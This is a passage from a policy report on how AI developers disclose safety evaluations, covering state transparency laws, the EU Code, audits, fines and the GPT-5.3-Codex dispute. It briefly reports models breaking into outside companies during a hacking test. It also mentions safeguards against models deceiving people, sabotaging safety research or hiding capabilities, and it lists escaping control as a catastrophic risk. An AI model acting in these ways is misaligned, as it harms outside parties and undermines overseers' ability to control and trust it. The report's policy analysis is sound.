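The main obstacle is that AI evaluations are much easier to run in secret than medical trials. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and often hundreds of patients, so an unregistered one is hard to hide. A developer can run many evaluations in an afternoon on its own computers. It could try twenty tests privately, register the twelve that went well, and then run those again for the record. The register would show only good results, though an embedded assessor with access to dated logs might notice the earlier tests.

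Registration would work better for evaluations that involve people, because these need recruits and take time, so developers would find it harder to run practice trials unnoticed. Some researchers, for example, measure whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about selective reporting in trials of AI, such as when a team runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

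Some of the most important findings are unplanned. OpenAI's models broke into outside companies during a hacking test, and no plan for that test would have included a count of those companies. A register of evaluations would therefore need a log of incidents beside it. A developer that chose its own entries could also register only easy tests and publish every result, so that nothing appeared to be missing.

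## What disclosure laws now require developers to report

A government could stop developers from registering only easy tests by writing the list of required tests itself. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for AI developers, and the European Union has a voluntary code, but none of them names a particular evaluation that every developer must run. Under the three state laws, each developer instead chooses its tests in its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for departing from that framework.

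### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of internal deployment. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under that framework, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

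New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), replaced the earlier text with duties that follow California's almost word for word.

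Illinois copied most of the duties in California's law and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such an audit.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary but helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Developers that sign the code must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They choose the tests themselves. Before they put a model on the market, they send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to BCLP's *The EU's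 General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | AI Act's duties in force since August 2025, Code voluntary |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
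| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The fines in the last column come from the AI Act, so they don't depend on whether a developer signed the Code.

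No US federal law requires comparable reports. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its act the following summer despite the administration's opposition. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, so Congress could still replace it.

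### Who sees what

| Duty | Who sees the result | Who chooses the evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (all three states) | The public, with redactions | The developer |
| Report at release (all three states) | The public, as summaries and with redactions | The developer, through its framework |
| Summary of risk from internal use (all three states) | State officials only | The developer |
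| Incident report (all three states) | State officials, with anonymized totals in a yearly report | None needed, since the law defines an incident |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | The public and state officials, both with redactions | The developer, because the auditor checks its compliance with its own framework |
| Framework and model report (EU Code) | The AI Office, with public summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risk | The developer, for dangers that the Code names |
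| Serious incident report (EU Code) | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | None needed |

The release report does the most to help readers interpret a missing result. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework and summarize the results. If it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows. A reader who finds neither a result nor a redaction can therefore suspect a violation. As the earlier example of 1,000 models showed, a missing score is much stronger evidence of a bad result once readers know that the developer ran the test and had no security reason to withhold the score. The law partly gives readers that knowledge, but only for tests that the developer clearly promises in its framework.

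Developers can get around this in at least two ways. The law requires summaries, so a developer might cover six tests in one sentence. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The wording seems to allow a developer to drop a test, release a model, and explain the change a few weeks later.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have the same ban. This ban comes closest to prohibiting selective disclosure. A court would have to decide whether a true but slanted summary counts as misleading. The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

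State officials receive reports about internal use that the public can't see. A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, the interval that Charnock and colleagues recommended, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state must agree to the schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from public records laws, so journalists can't use those laws to obtain them. The reporting duty covers only assessments that a developer has made and doesn't require a minimum number.

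Incident reports are just as confidential. New York and Illinois require them within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. An event like the Hugging Face attack, which fell below California's threshold, would probably not have to be reported in those states either.

### What the Illinois auditor could catch

The Illinois audit is the strongest check on omissions in the three state laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The audit covers the developer's duties to follow its framework and summarize results at release, as well as the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare the internal results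 with the system card and report any assessment the developer left out. The act also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make it easier for outsiders to compare releases.

The arrangement has some of the weaknesses that the Gujarat experiment exposed. The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The act forbids financial interests between the two and payment that depends on the findings, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. The developer may also ban note-taking and copying, and even the state normally receives a redacted report.

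NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose of these audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promised to test its model's knowledge of biological weapons and then hid the score would risk failing the audit, but one that never promised the test could pass.

### How much the fines matter

The state fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose California were certain to catch an omission and fine the developer $1 million. Under the 0.43 threshold from the earlier greenwash example, the fine alone would stop the developer from always hiding failures only if the difference in value between a reassuring result and a worrying one was less than about $2.3 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, takes in that much in less than two days.

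The state could count several violations, and a finding by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and perhaps drive away customers. The publicity and any loss of customers would probably matter more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover, so a developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million. But the reports that the AI Office would use to detect a violation are mostly not public, so its own staff would have to do more of the detecting.

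### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both the allegation and OpenAI's response. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, meaning the company considered it capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

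OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the release would have violated state law as well as broken a promise, because SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding.

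OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

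OpenAI and The Midas Project then argued over whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this. It relied on proxy evaluations, which measure something related, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't prove that the new one fell short. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

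California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine over the allegation appears to have become public since. The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the company's testing and the Hugging Face attack.

The case shows that outsiders can use a published framework to find a gap between what a developer promised and what it reported. The Midas Project relied only on public documents. OpenAI had promised safeguards for models at a certain level and said that a model had reached that level, but the Midas Project couldn't find those safeguards in the safety report. A critic could have made the same comparison before 2026, but OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment.

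OpenAI had a large advantage in the argument, though, because it had written the promise, defined the level, chosen the proxy tests and judged the results. It also published its interpretation together with the model whose release depended on that interpretation. If someone else had written the rule, they could have said what it meant.

The law may also encourage developers to promise less. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so a developer that plainly breaks a clear promise has little defence. Developers can reduce this risk by making vaguer promises or fewer of them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it. That fairly describes most of the law, and the dispute suggests that even these requirements are hard to enforce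 when the plan is unclear.

### Why Congress could list toxic chemicals

Factory managers have much less room for this kind of argument. The US Toxics Release Inventory, one of the databases behind Trucost's pollution estimates, lists the chemicals that factories must report. In general, a plant in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees has to file if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. A manager whose plant processed 30,000 pounds of a listed solvent can't argue that the threshold applies only together with something else.

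Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It could settle on a list of more than 300 chemicals quickly because it combined existing lists from Maryland and New Jersey. Chemicals are also unusually easy to list, because each has a registry number that identifies it whatever a company calls it, and anyone can weigh it. AI safety tests can't be identified and measured as consistently.

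Congress also didn't have to decide how much worse one chemical was than another to create the inventory, because the 25,000-pound threshold only triggers reporting and was never meant as a safe dose. Trucost and others later put prices on the damage. Lawmakers who want developers to report on biological weapons and hacking likewise don't have to agree first on which is worse.

The list has changed a good deal since 1986. The EPA can add and remove chemicals, anyone can petition it to do so, and the list now has about 800 entries. But it has omitted important dangers for long periods. Congress added PFOA, the chemical in the DuPont case, only in 2020, with a threshold of 100 pounds. A regulator can list only the dangers it knows about, and developers usually see new dangers in their models first.

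### Flexible duties or a common minimum

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Under the law, companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

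The argument is strong for particular tests. If a law had named the 2024 version of AIR-BENCH, developers would now be reporting flattering scores, and they would have a strong incentive to train for the test. If the legislature then took two years to replace it, the law would be requiring a test that was no longer very informative.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. It gives California's officials summaries and incident reports and protects employees who come forward, but it gives officials no routine right to inspect a developer's test records or run their own tests. They can obtain records in an investigation or a lawsuit, but by then they already suspect something. California has so far relied more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious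 incidents. They also treat the right level of detail in a framework as an open question, which was the central issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Some contributors have since joined organizations with an interest in the answer. One author now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser to the project is at OpenAI.

In support of a common minimum standard, ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. It adds that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. In its earlier paper, ARI proposed letting federal agencies set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

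ARI also criticized SB 53 for having no built-in way to be updated. An early draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027. These will address only how the law defines the models and developers it covers, and nobody is assigned to recommend tests.

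The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a common minimum could specify dangers rather than a fixed list of tests, and the dangers change much more slowly than the tests do. California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk by the same three routes: a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The EU's four dangers overlap heavily with these. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that state and international rules also agree on the basic duties, such as keeping a safety framework and assessing dangerous capabilities.

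A law could therefore name the dangers and specify what a developer must report about each one. For cyberattacks, for example, the developer would list every evaluation it ran, with the date, the version, whether safeguards were on, and either the result or a reason for withholding it. If it ran none, it would have to say so. This form would have worked in 2024 and would still work now, although the tests are different. An auditor could check the list against the logs, and the developer couldn't shorten the list by rewriting its framework.

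The form wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a weak test. For that, someone outside the company has to decide which tests are good enough and keep revising the decision. EPA does this for chemicals, and New York has begun to move in that direction. The RAISE Act allows the new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting and publication requirements. A bill from May 2026, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year in light of new science, new models and recent incidents. Leaving the tests out of the statute answers the objection that legislatures are too slow, but an annual review could still be slow for a field in which developers release new models every few weeks. The office would also need staff who understand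 the tests as well as the developers do.

California may be the first to set state standards for AI developers and require independent testing. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An analysis of SB 813 for the California State Assembly, written before he signed it, describes a state commission that would develop and publish AI standards. On 18 November 2026, Newsom also recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These recommendations are only proposals, but Governor-elect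 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
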